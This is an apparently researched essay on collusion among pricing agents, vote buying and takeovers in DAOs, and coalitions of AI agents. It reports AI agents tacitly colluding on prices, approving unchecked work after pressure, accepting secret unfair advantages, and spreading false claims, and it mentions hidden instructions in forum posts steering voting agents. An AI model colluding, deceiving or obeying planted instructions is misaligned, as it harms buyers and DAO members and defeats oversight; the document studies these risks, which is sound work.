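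The pool's operator has even more influence because it runs the software that interprets every owner's wishes. Balietti and colleagues warn that AI decisions are largely opaque and that there may be no accountable person behind them. One user told Event Horizon that every attempt to override an agent's vote had failed. Event Horizon suggested treating continued use as a sign that users were satisfied, but people who use an agent to avoid governance are unlikely to check how it votes, so they may not notice a problem. A better test would be to ask a random sample of owners how they would vote before showing them their agent's choice.

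People can also write proposals to appeal to the model. Rehm's fishery experiment showed how strongly a law's wording and timing can affect AI voters. An attacker with access to the model a DAO uses could privately test many versions of a proposal and submit the one that gets the most support. If several DAOs use that model, the same wording might work in all of them.

Event Horizon let its agents read forum discussions as well as proposals, so they could see criticism that the proposer left out. But anyone with a forum account could also try to influence them, including with hidden instructions like those that fooled some shopping agents in Microsoft's market. Capponi and colleagues leave adversarial tests to future work. Until someone runs such tests, it seems safer for a person to cast the vote on large or contested proposals, with advice from agents using more than one model.

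## How agents that set prices come to collude

Collusion is easier to test for in prices than in votes. Researchers know the costs and demand in a simulated market, so they can calculate what competing sellers would charge and compare it with what the agents charge. Most of this research concerns tacit collusion, in which sellers make no agreement.

### Why rivals may hold back

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make every round. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both firms make 20 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 400. Neither could earn more by changing its own output alone, so this is the competitive outcome.

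Both firms would earn more if both produced less. A monopolist would make 30 units and sell them at 70 each. If the firms split that output, each makes 15 units and earns 450. But each then has a reason to cheat. If its rival still makes 15 units, a firm earns the most by making 22.5, which lowers the price to 62.5. It earns 506.25 in that round, and its rival's profit falls to 337.50.

If the firms met only once, they would end up competing. If they meet repeatedly, each may hold back for fear of losing the other's cooperation. Suppose each firm makes 15 units until somebody cheats, and 20 units in every round after that. Let δ be the value a firm puts on profit in the next round relative to the same profit now. Colluding forever is worth

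450 / (1 − δ)

and cheating now is worth

506.25 + 400 × δ / (1 − δ)

Colluding is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (506.25 − 450) / (506.25 − 400) ≈ 0.53

Each firm therefore needs to value profit in the next round at least 53% as much as profit in the present one. Sellers that change prices every hour should easily meet this condition, because an hour's delay hardly reduces the value of a profit. A firm that expects to close soon might not meet it.

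With ten firms, the same calculation gives a higher threshold:

| | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit when competing | 400 | 29.75 |
| Each firm's profit when colluding | 450 | 90 |
| A firm's profit in the round it cheats | 506.25 | 272.25 |
| Lowest δ that sustains collusion | 0.53 | 0.75 |

A colluding firm now makes only 3 units, and it can triple its profit for one round by making 16.5. Patient sellers could still meet the threshold of 0.75. They may have more trouble settling on a plan, because competing in every round is also stable, and so are many outcomes in between. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory shows which outcomes can last but not which one sellers will reach.

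The threat of punishment also works only if firms notice cheating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add the probability that a rival notices, ρ, to the condition:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ × (C − N))

Here D is the profit from cheating, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from competing. In the two-firm example, the threshold is 0.53 if the rival always notices cheating, 0.69 if it notices half the time, and 0.92 if it notices one time in ten.

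Public prices make cheating easier to notice. If the ten firms could see only the market price, they couldn't tell whether a fall came from cheating or weak demand, or who had cheated. If every firm posts its own price, the others can see who cut it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a case in which container-shipping companies used public announcements to signal future price rises to each other. In 2016 the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, but didn't fine them.

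### The early experiments

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning algorithms can collude on their own. The algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. Two such algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, much as theory suggests. However, real sellers seemed unlikely to use them because they needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

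*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the learning algorithms with GPT-4, which needs no such training. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for itself to use in the next round. Their instructions were to earn the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Unlike the firms in the example above, the agents chose prices instead of quantities and sold slightly different products. On a scale where each unit costs $1, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

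Prices were above the competitive level with both main prompts, but they depended heavily on the wording. Agents told to avoid "actions which undermine profitability" charged the most and earned close to the monopoly profit. Agents told that undercutting usually increases sales charged about $1.69 on average.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Agents then charged about 4 cents more on average, roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. Concern about price wars therefore seems to cause some of the overpricing, but these effects are small.

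Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. Lin and colleagues (2024) had two firms, run by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, make two products, and gave each firm a cost advantage in a different one. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply, although the agents could not communicate.

Dividing products between firms is harder to recognise as collusion than a high price, because some specialisation is efficient. Suppose two firms can both make two products, each with the demand from the earlier example. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete, both products sell at 63.33 and each firm earns about 722. If each firm drops its costlier product, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 900. The split saves production costs, but buyers lose more than the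 firms gain.

### Newer models

These early experiments used models that are now several generations old. When Fish and colleagues repeated theirs with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79. The agents earned 43% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over competitive firms, so the more capable model still priced above the competitive level.

Smaller models can also collude. *Position* (2026) reports tacit collusion among agents running on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the main tests, the agents started with the assumption that prices should be near the competitive level. Random noise did not prevent collusion and may have made it worse.

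In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), optimising the agents' prompts made their prices steadier and their profits more equal, and the effect carried over to new markets. The optimised prompts contained tactics such as keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller. A company that tuned its agent only for profit might end up with similar instructions without asking for collusion.

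Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies and the least reasoning each model allowed. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The table gives results for markets where all four sellers used the same model.

| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit earned |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
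| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT sellers weren't competing. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so buyers paid more and the sellers gained nothing. Calling this collusion seems misleading, even though a regulator who looked only at prices would rank it worst of the four cases.

Using several models in one market did not reduce collusion on average. Lee found significantly less collusion when each seller used a different model, but mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than markets where every seller used the same one of those models. Gemini opened with the highest price and largely kept to it, while Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents lower and earned more. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling. Mixing models may help with shared errors in voting, but it does not reliably prevent high prices.

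Newer models have also divided markets. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by Lin and colleagues with newer models to get a baseline for testing penalties. Half of the runs without safeguards ended in severe collusion. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

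If agents collude only because they are rewarded for it, they should stop when the reward stops. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this outside pricing, with agents under a verification rule they could not satisfy. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a task of this kind in *PROVE*, where they train agents against collusion. Two agents may approve each other's work only after reading its full log, but the logs are too long to send. Agents that follow the rule are repeatedly told that they have rejected good work, and they gradually start approving work without checking it.

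The agents in *Sticky Collusion* kept colluding after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. A penalty had no significant effect, and a message about an audit worked with only one of the three models. Replacing one agent ended that pair's collusion, but the remaining agent behaved as before. Wiping the agents' memory ended collusion in all three models, but removing only one part of the memory left collusion in place in 8 of 9 cases.

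Pricing agents might respond differently, because a seller loses money as soon as a rival undercuts it. But they too carry notes from one round to the next. If a DAO replaced a suspect pricing agent and gave the new agent the old one's notes, it could pass on the habit it was trying to remove.

### Are high prices a mistake?

An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never learn that undercutting rivals is profitable, so its prices stay high even though it isn't rewarding or punishing anyone. Lee notes that several economists think this explains some of the apparent collusion among learning algorithms.

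Bichler and colleagues found some support for this view. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, and ran each pairing for 10 million rounds. Of the 28 pairings, 21 did not involve an algorithm called UCB, and 20 of those ended near the competitive price. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed close to the maximum. High prices among such algorithms are therefore far from inevitable, at least in this market.

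Slow learning can still be costly for buyers. When neither algorithm used its rival's prices to learn, the median time to reach competitive prices was about 600,000 rounds, or 68 years at one round an hour.

Poor exploration is a less convincing explanation of high prices when the agents are language models. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 settled at the competitive price of $1.47 when told to care only about the present round, and at $1.80 when told to value the next round at 95% of the present one. Agents that were bad at finding profitable prices should not have responded this way. However, Fish and colleagues found that a vaguer instruction to prefer earlier profits left GPT-4's average price almost unchanged, so a seller can't count on such wording to prevent collusion.

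### How much the set-up matters

Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can collude or compete depending on the information it receives. Agents that set a price every round, after reading the full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Other agents read summaries of their own results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. When two of these agents were paired, prices fell close to the competitive level.

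The researchers then changed the features of the set-up one at a time. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most, though individual runs varied widely. Letting the agent choose a mix of prices rather than a single price made little difference. The effect of hiding the rival's price fits the repeated-game theory, because an agent that can't see a rival's price has trouble punishing a cut. Keppo and colleagues similarly found that the average price was 7% above the competitive level when only one of two agents could see the other's past prices, compared with 22% when both could.

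Collusion also depends on the type of opponent. Keppo and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning algorithm, and the two never settled on a shared price. The lower of their final prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the algorithm had stopped learning and 8% when it was still learning.

Sellers may have good reason to adopt language-model agents even if the agents don't collude. Language-model agents that Bichler and colleagues supplied with summaries earned 71% to 72% of all profits over 2,000 rounds against four standard algorithms, mainly by undercutting. But an algorithm that could use its rival's prices to work out what every other price would have earned made 71% of the profits against an agent that was trying to keep prices high. If language-model agents replace the slower algorithms because they win customers, they may later compete mostly with each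 other, and prices will then depend on how their owners have set them up.

### More sellers and new entrants

Most of these markets have two sellers, and in theory collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five patient agents. They reported prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above $1.47, respectively, which is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

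| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, extra sellers reduce collusion less than the reported figures suggest. In markets with three sellers, all three charged the full monopoly price. In markets with five, the sellers had not settled on a shared price after 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest of their final prices was on average 15% above the competitive level. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) also found prices above the competitive level with five GPT-4 firms that chose how much to produce, though it reports only three runs of that test.

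The main pricing experiments also leave out new entrants, which can quickly undo collusion. In the two-firm example, suppose the firms are each making 15 units when a third arrives. The newcomer's best choice is also to make 15 units, which lowers the price from 70 to 55. Three competing firms would each make 15 units too, so the original two no longer gain anything by restricting their output. Idowu and colleagues describe a real case in French mobile telecoms, where three companies avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth entered in 2012. All three then launched cheaper brands.

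In another respect, the experiments may understate the risk, because the agents could communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Pricing software in real markets

Sellers have used pricing software for years, but Keppo and colleagues note that pricing by language models is too recent to have produced public data at scale. The evidence from real markets is therefore about other kinds of pricing software.

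German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied in 2024, may be the most informative case. Lee reports that they found margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software only helped a station respond better to its customers, a single adopter should have benefited too. The pattern suggests weaker competition, although owners chose when to adopt the software and may have had other reasons to expect higher margins.

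Musolff (2022) found patterns of price changes on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster software. A slow seller has less reason to cut its price if it expects a faster rival to match the cut immediately. This can keep prices high without a shared algorithm or any learning.

Use of such software is growing. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had increased more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Higher markups could also come from tailoring prices more closely to demand, so they are weak evidence of collusion.

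### What this could mean for DAOs

None of these experiments or field studies involved DAOs, so what follows is inference. A DAO that runs an exchange sets a trading fee, and one that runs a lending protocol earns the difference between what borrowers pay and what depositors receive. If a few large DAOs offer similar services, they can compete or hold back, like the two firms in the example.

Several features of DAOs should make collusion easier. Their fees and rates are public, so rivals would almost always notice a cut, and an agent could read the full price history that kept prices high in the tests by Bichler and colleagues. Slow voting may also help sustain collusion, since a proposed fee cut can be public for weeks before the final vote. A rival that acted quickly could match the cut almost as soon as it took effect, leaving the first DAO little time to gain customers. Without the 506.25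 from a round of cheating, even an impatient firm would have no reason to cheat.

The required forum discussion also lets members say publicly what they would charge if a rival did the same. These statements would resemble the announcements the Commission stopped in container shipping, but a DAO can't easily avoid them if its members are to debate fees before voting.

Shared token holders could weaken competition further. In the two-firm example, a firm that cheats gains 56.25 for a round, and its rival loses 112.50. A voter who owns 2% of the cheating firm and more than 1% of the rival would lose money even in that round, before any punishment. Eisermann and colleagues found overlaps between token holders that make such losses plausible, though nobody appears to have tested the effect on fee votes.

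New competitors are the main force against collusion. Anyone can copy an exchange's published contracts and charge less, but the new exchange also needs liquidity. In the earlier example of a constant-product pool, buying 100 ALD costs about 10% more from a pool with a tenth of the reserves, so even a zero fee would not make up for the smaller pool. New exchanges could therefore compete for small trades sooner than for large ones. Lending may be easier to enter at a small scale, although a borrower who wants a large loan still needs a lender with large deposits.

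The risk of collusion would probably be greatest if a few established DAOs let agents adjust fees within a range that members had approved. Agents could then respond to each other's fee changes within minutes, and nobody would have to propose or vote for a higher fee. A DAO could reduce the risk by giving its agent only summaries of its own results, but this would work only if the agent also couldn't read the public ledger.

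### Why competition law struggles with tacit collusion

Competition law generally treats collusion as illegal only if there is an agreement, and agents that only watch and respond to each other's prices may never make one. Their owners may not know what strategy the agents have adopted. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion with other sellers, its answer was no. A merchant could accept this answer in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices.

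It is also unclear who should be liable. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which followed with slightly lower prices. Penalising only the seller that led prices up would miss those that profited most, while penalising the followers would punish them for charging less than the leader.

Authorities can act more easily when competitors share pricing software. The US Justice Department brought a case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to Keppo and colleagues, the case targeted the information sharing that made coordination possible. Restricting what data such software may combine could make coordination harder even if nobody can prove the algorithm's purpose. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's data, which gives this approach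 some support.

US senators also introduced a bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning puts pressure on companies to understand their pricing software, but it doesn't change the need to prove an agreement.

Limits on sharing private data would do little to prevent collusion between DAOs, because their fees and transactions are already public. Their discussions could matter more as evidence. Fish and colleagues quote advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn that it is a warning sign when a business adopts software believing that rivals also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. A company might keep such reasoning private, but a DAO that chose its pricing agent for this reason could leave a record of it on its forum.

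## Coalitions and vote buying

A coalition of voters can be easier to hold together than a group of sellers colluding on prices, because somebody can pay the voters, while the sellers have to trust each other not to undercut the agreed price. A smart contract can release the money only to those who voted as agreed.

### Why votes are cheap

In an example from Buterin's *Votes as buy orders*, an attacker wants a DAO to pass a decision that would gain the attacker 20,000 points but make each of 1,000 voters lose 100. Each voter has a 1% chance of deciding the result, so voting for the attacker loses them 1 point on average. A bribe of 5 points therefore leaves them 4 points better off on average. If every voter accepts, the attacker pays 5,000 points and gains 20,000, while the voters lose 100,000 from the decision.

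The bribe works because a voter who accepts it bears, on average, only 1 point of harm out of 1,000. A commenter on the post pointed out that the 1% depends on how close people expect the vote to be. If they expect the attacker to win easily, their own votes hardly matter and an even smaller bribe is enough.

More generally, a voter who cares only about money should accept any bribe larger than

p × s × L

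where p is the chance of deciding the vote, s is the voter's share of the tokens and L is the loss to all holders together. Suppose a bad proposal would cut the total value of ALD by $100 million. Cedar owns 8% of ALD and would lose $8 million, so if it has a 50% chance of deciding the vote, it should want at least $4 million. If 1,000 small holders own the same 8% between them and each has a 1% chance, each should accept anything over $80. Their votes would cost about $80,000 in total.

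Spreading tokens widely can therefore make a DAO cheaper to bribe. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) reaches this conclusion for an outside briber. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, applies similar reasoning to miners, who process transactions on some blockchains. However, *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, suggests that bribing a few delegates could be much cheaper than bribing token holders. The two claims are compatible because a delegate may cast as many votes as Cedar while owning almost no tokens. Such a delegate loses little from a bad decision and may refuse a bribe mainly to protect their reputation.

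Secret ballots make bribery harder, since a voter can take the money and vote the other way. Most DAO votes are public, so a smart contract can check how somebody voted before paying them. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues more broadly that any system where people create their own keys is open to vote buying. Proving that each voter is a unique human would not solve this, because a real person can still sell a vote.

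A bribe can also be hard to recognise. Buterin gives the example of an exchange that pays generous interest on deposits of a governance token and then votes with the deposits. An attacker can also gain votes without risking a loss by buying tokens while betting that their price will fall.

### The P + epsilon bribe

Some bribes may cost nothing. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes one that Andrew Miller devised against systems that reward voters for agreeing with the majority. An oracle can work this way, with voters reporting a fact and those in the majority earning a reward, P. If voters expect each other to be truthful, telling the truth pays.

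Suppose an oracle has 101 voters, the reward is $10 and the true answer is "no". A briber promises $11 to everyone who votes "yes" if "yes" loses, and nothing if "yes" wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

| | Vote "no" | Vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" wins | $10 | $11 |
| "Yes" wins | $0 | $10 |

Voting "yes" pays more in both rows, so voters who care only about money vote "yes". They collect their usual $10 from the oracle, and the briber pays nothing. Even voters who are sure the bribe will fail have a reason to accept it, because the briber has promised to cover their loss. The briber only has to show that it has $550, because at most 50 people can vote "yes" and still lose.

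The one exception is when 51 people vote "no" and 50 vote "yes". A "no" voter who switches then makes "yes" win and still earns $10. Nobody gains by switching, and the briber has to pay the full $550. A commenter in a 2015 LessWrong thread that DanielVarga started, *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* was puzzled by the claim that accepting the bribe is always the best choice. Here, accepting is only as good as refusing.

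Voters could deliberately aim for such a split, for instance by each voting "no" with 60% probability. The oracle would then still give the correct answer, and the voters would take some of the briber's money. Buterin doubts that this would last, because each voter would earn more by always voting "yes" and leaving the others to vote "no".

The attack depends on a believable promise to pay, and holding the money in a contract can make the promise believable. It also assumes that voters know about the promise and that few of them would vote truthfully if they lost money by it. If 51 of the 101 voters would vote truthfully however much they lost, the attack fails.

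One defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, requires voters to put down a deposit, and those in the minority lose more of it when the vote is close. With deposits of $1,000, someone who votes "yes" and narrowly loses gives up $1,000 as well as the $10 reward. The briber has to promise each voter more than $1,010 and set aside over $50,500. The attack still costs nothing if it works, but fewer people can afford to try it.

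Another defence is to let the next round of voters decide who deserved a reward in this one, so that a briber has to corrupt every later round too. But a briber who actually pays for one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to go along. Buterin adds that mining has survived despite a similar flaw, perhaps because enough miners are honest to make an attack risky. Oracles may benefit from the same honesty, but it is hard to know in advance how much there is.

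The bribe is a greater threat when several DAOs share an oracle, or a court whose paid jurors vote on disputes. The promised bribe depends on the voters' rewards and deposits, but the briber's gain grows with the amount of money that depends on the answer. Suppose a false answer would let the briber take $40,000 from each DAO that relies on it, and a failed attack would cost the full $50,500. With one DAO, the attack is worthwhile only if it has more than a 56% chance of success. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all rely on the same answer, a 30% chance is enough. A DAO that compares the voters' deposits only with its own money would underestimate this risk.

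### Paying for votes on Curve

The best-established market for DAO votes is for votes on how the exchange Curve divides its rewards. Curve gives new CRV tokens to people who supply liquidity to its pools, and holders who have locked up their CRV can vote on how to divide the new tokens among the pools. A DAO that has issued its own token wants a large pool for it because traders lose less on each trade in a larger pool. To attract liquidity, the DAO can reward providers itself or pay Curve's voters to direct CRV to its pool.

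Convex made such payments easier to organise. It collects and locks CRV from many holders, and people who lock Convex's own token decide how all of that CRV is voted. A DAO can therefore pay Convex's voters instead of looking for individual CRV holders. This is the same kind of indirect control that Index Coop offered over Aave.

Suppose Curve hands out $1 million of CRV in a week, and Birch wants 2% of that for its pool. If voters accept $12,000 to direct that $20,000 to the pool, the pool gets $8,000 more in rewards than if Birch had spent the $12,000 on rewards itself. Other DAOs can outbid Birch, which should push the price towards $20,000.

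Colebrander and Nave report in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that Hidden Hand, a marketplace for vote payments, has handled over $35 million and charges voters 4% of what they claim. The total includes payments for votes on similar protocols such as Balancer, so it is not a figure for Curve or Convex alone.

Supporters see this as open bargaining. Curve's rules leave the division to the voters, the offers are public, and any DAO can make one. However, new CRV dilutes every holder's share, so if the pool that pays voters the most brings Curve little business, the voters profit at the expense of other holders. Colebrander and Nave also point out that the system favours DAOs with large treasuries. Open bargaining still seems a fair description, mainly because the vote only divides rewards that Curve would hand out anyway.

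DAOs have also paid for votes when more was at stake. Fei had merged with a lending protocol, Rari Capital, to form Tribe DAO. In April 2022 an attacker took $80 million from Rari's lending pools, and two other DAOs, Olympus and Frax, together lost about $21 million. Tribe's members voted to compensate the victims, then narrowly voted to cancel the plan. Olympus and Frax publicly offered TRIBE holders about $0.10 per token, or over $9 million in total, to support full repayment. Tribe's members approved the repayment that September.

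Colebrander and Nave discuss the case when asking whether vote buying can be altruistic. Olympus and Frax had a good claim, and other victims benefited too. But Olympus and Frax stood to recover more than twice what they offered, and a DAO with a bad claim could have made the same offer. The earlier vote had been close, so the payments may well have decided the result, though some holders probably changed their minds for other reasons.

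### Renting votes in Arbitrum

Token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi, which offers the whole block to a buyer for one ordinary proposal or election at a time. In April 2025 somebody paid 5 ETH, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in the election of an Arbitrum oversight committee, where a seat paid about 66 ETH over the year. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion*, the tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15% of their value.

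The candidate who received the votes had not asked for them, and disclosed that they had been bought. Other delegates moved their support to rival candidates, and the candidate lost. A reply in *DAO Discussion* notes that LobbyFi was Arbitrum's largest delegate at the time. A single wallet had supplied 98% of LobbyFi's votes.

One delegate called the service "transparent lobbying with a paper trail" and argued that a ban would only push the deals into private chats. The purchase was defeated because it was visible, which supports this view. Another delegate objected that ordinary voters can't add to their voting power once a vote has started, while LobbyFi's customers can. The comparison with Curve is also weaker here, because the committee oversees spending and the buyer has almost no stake in how well it does that. LobbyFi's team says it won't sell votes on proposals it considers harmful,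 but the DAO's safety then depends on the team's judgement.

In late 2025 blockful, a company that works on DAO security, bought votes for itself in the election of Arbitrum's Security Council. Any nine of the council's 12 members can together make emergency changes to the network. One delegate put the price of the votes at 1.4 ETH. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the company announced the purchase, called it a stress test and offered to resign if elected. Delegates who still had votes to cast pushed it out of the top six. Critics replied that blockful had created the emergency it wanted to study, and that even a brief term would have caused risk and extra work.

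A malicious buyer would have been less open about its plans. blockful estimated that about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million, would guarantee a seat. Colebrander and Nave estimate that forcing through a harmful proposal would take about 200 million ARB, when only about 75 million was available to rent or borrow. Elections are therefore easier to attack than proposal votes, at least in a DAO as large as Arbitrum.

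### Takeovers

In smaller DAOs, one person can gather enough votes to take control. Build Finance was a DAO that funded new ventures. In February 2022, after a failed first attempt, one member collected enough tokens to pass a proposal that let them issue more. The member issued over a billion tokens, sold off the DAO's holdings and made about 160 ETH, or $470,000. The other members no longer had enough votes to change the rules.

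Two months later, an attacker borrowed enough money to win a vote at Beanstalk, a stablecoin issuer, and emptied its reserves. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. When it reopened in August, members voted off-chain, and a multi-signature wallet carried out their decisions.

Compound's case is less clear. In July 2024 its members voted by 682,191 to 633,636 to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into a product run by a group of large holders called the Golden Boys. Many delegates called this an attack on the treasury. The group said it had bought its tokens and won under the rules. It gave up the plan in return for a proposal to share some of Compound's income with people who lock their COMP.

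The Golden Boys' defence is correct under the voting rules, but those rules did not protect the losing side from a majority that wanted to pay itself. The same gap let the Build Finance member win a vote and take everything. Public pressure led to the settlement at Compound, but it works better on people who expect to stay in the DAO than on someone who plans to take the money and leave.

### Do AI agents form coalitions?

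The evidence on coalitions of AI agents comes from simulations. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave teams of agents three kinds of shared work: moving patients and supplies through hospitals, dividing up software tasks, and scheduling meetings. The agents talk, and then each one acts. Because every combination of actions has a score, the researchers can measure how far a team falls short:

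loss = best joint score − actual joint score

A coalition can also gain without reducing the total reward, so the paper compares its members' losses with everyone else's. An agent's loss is the extra reward it could have earned by acting differently while the others acted as they did. If coalition members lose 2 points on average and the other agents lose 5, the coalition's advantage is 3. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

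In the main test, two agents in each team got a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models and compared each with the same team without the channel:

| | Models where the pair's advantage rose | Models where the message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair told to maximise its joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Pair given no such instruction | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |

The abstract describes the second row as evidence that most models have a propensity to collude. That claim is too strong, since 11 of 19 is close to what chance would produce. The pair's average advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. Message ratings rose by a small but reliable 0.51. Some of that increase may reflect ordinary teamwork. In one sample message from an uninstructed pair, an agent says which task it will take and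 suggests avoiding duplicates.

One model did show a gain when the researchers ran more trials. With 50 runs, pairs using GPT-4.1-mini increased their advantage by 2.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already shown a large gain, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Agents also planned to collude and then failed to, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct gained little from a coalition even when they acted first and had better options available. More aggressive instructions did not help them either. A simple request to maximise the pair's reward increased the pair's advantage more than detailed encouragement to deceive did.

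A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise some false alarms, but one that checks only the team's overall loss could miss real coalitions. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually did better than the other agents while the team's overall loss stayed normal. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful. This suggests that a DAO should most closely watch agents with unusual power, such as the operator of a large pool of votes. The experiments mostly used teams running on one model, and each agent made its choices in a single episode, so they provide little evidence about coalitions that build up over many votes.

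*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) measured how often agents in competitive games choose to collude when they are free to refuse. Ten of twelve models accepted a secret advantage at least 98% of the time, even when told it was unfair to the other players. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer was worded neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the two advantages 100% and 49% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 58% and 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer when it was described as unfair but accepted the neutral version.

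These rates probably overstate how inclined the agents were to collude. The same ten models accepted fair tools 95% to 100% of the time, so they may accept almost anything that looks useful. An alliance also required the invited partner to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it mostly invited Claude, which refused, so its alliances formed only 30% of the time with one advantage and 3% with the other.

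### What AI agents could change

Bribing many small holders is cheap in theory, but somebody has to find them and agree on terms. The 1,000 ALD holders in the earlier example would accept about $80,000 in total. If each deal took an hour of work at $50 an hour, bargaining would add $50,000. AI agents could remove most of that cost, as the 186 deals in Anthropic's Project Deal suggest. A contract that makes everyone the same offer already avoids bargaining, so agents would matter most for deals that differ from voter to voter, such as one with a delegate in Alder who might want a grant from Birch instead of money.

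Agents might also accept bribes more readily than people do. In the discussion of *Votes as buy orders*, one commenter joked that only game theory professors would fall for the bribe, because most people follow others or expect punishment. An agent instructed to maximise its owner's income might reason like those professors.

Copies of one model could respond to a bribe differently from voters who decide separately. In the P + epsilon example, each voter earns $10 whether everyone votes "yes" or everyone votes "no", so the voters as a group gain nothing from the bribe. The bribe works only because each voter decides separately. An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does has no financial reason to lie. But if the shared model accepts the bribe, every copy accepts it at once.

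False identities are another way to build a coalition. They help when a DAO counts people, as Event Horizon's pool did, or uses quadratic voting, where a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens. Under quadratic voting, one wallet with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. If the owner splits the tokens among 100 wallets, each has 10 votes, and together they have 1,000. False identities add nothing when each token carries one vote, since 100 wallets with one token each have the same power as one wallet with 100.

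Quadratic voting is meant to give small holders more influence. It could also help a briber, because small holders' votes, which are the cheapest to buy, would count for more. AI agents could make false identities more convincing by giving each one its own writing style and a history of forum posts.

Such identities can also sway voters who take repetition as evidence. In *COLOSSEUM*'s meeting task, several agents repeated the same false claim that a colleague was unavailable. The other agents' belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it, although the effect on the schedules was smaller. Agents might also coordinate in ways that outsiders can't see, which would make it harder to tell whether agents that vote the same way are colluding or decided independently.

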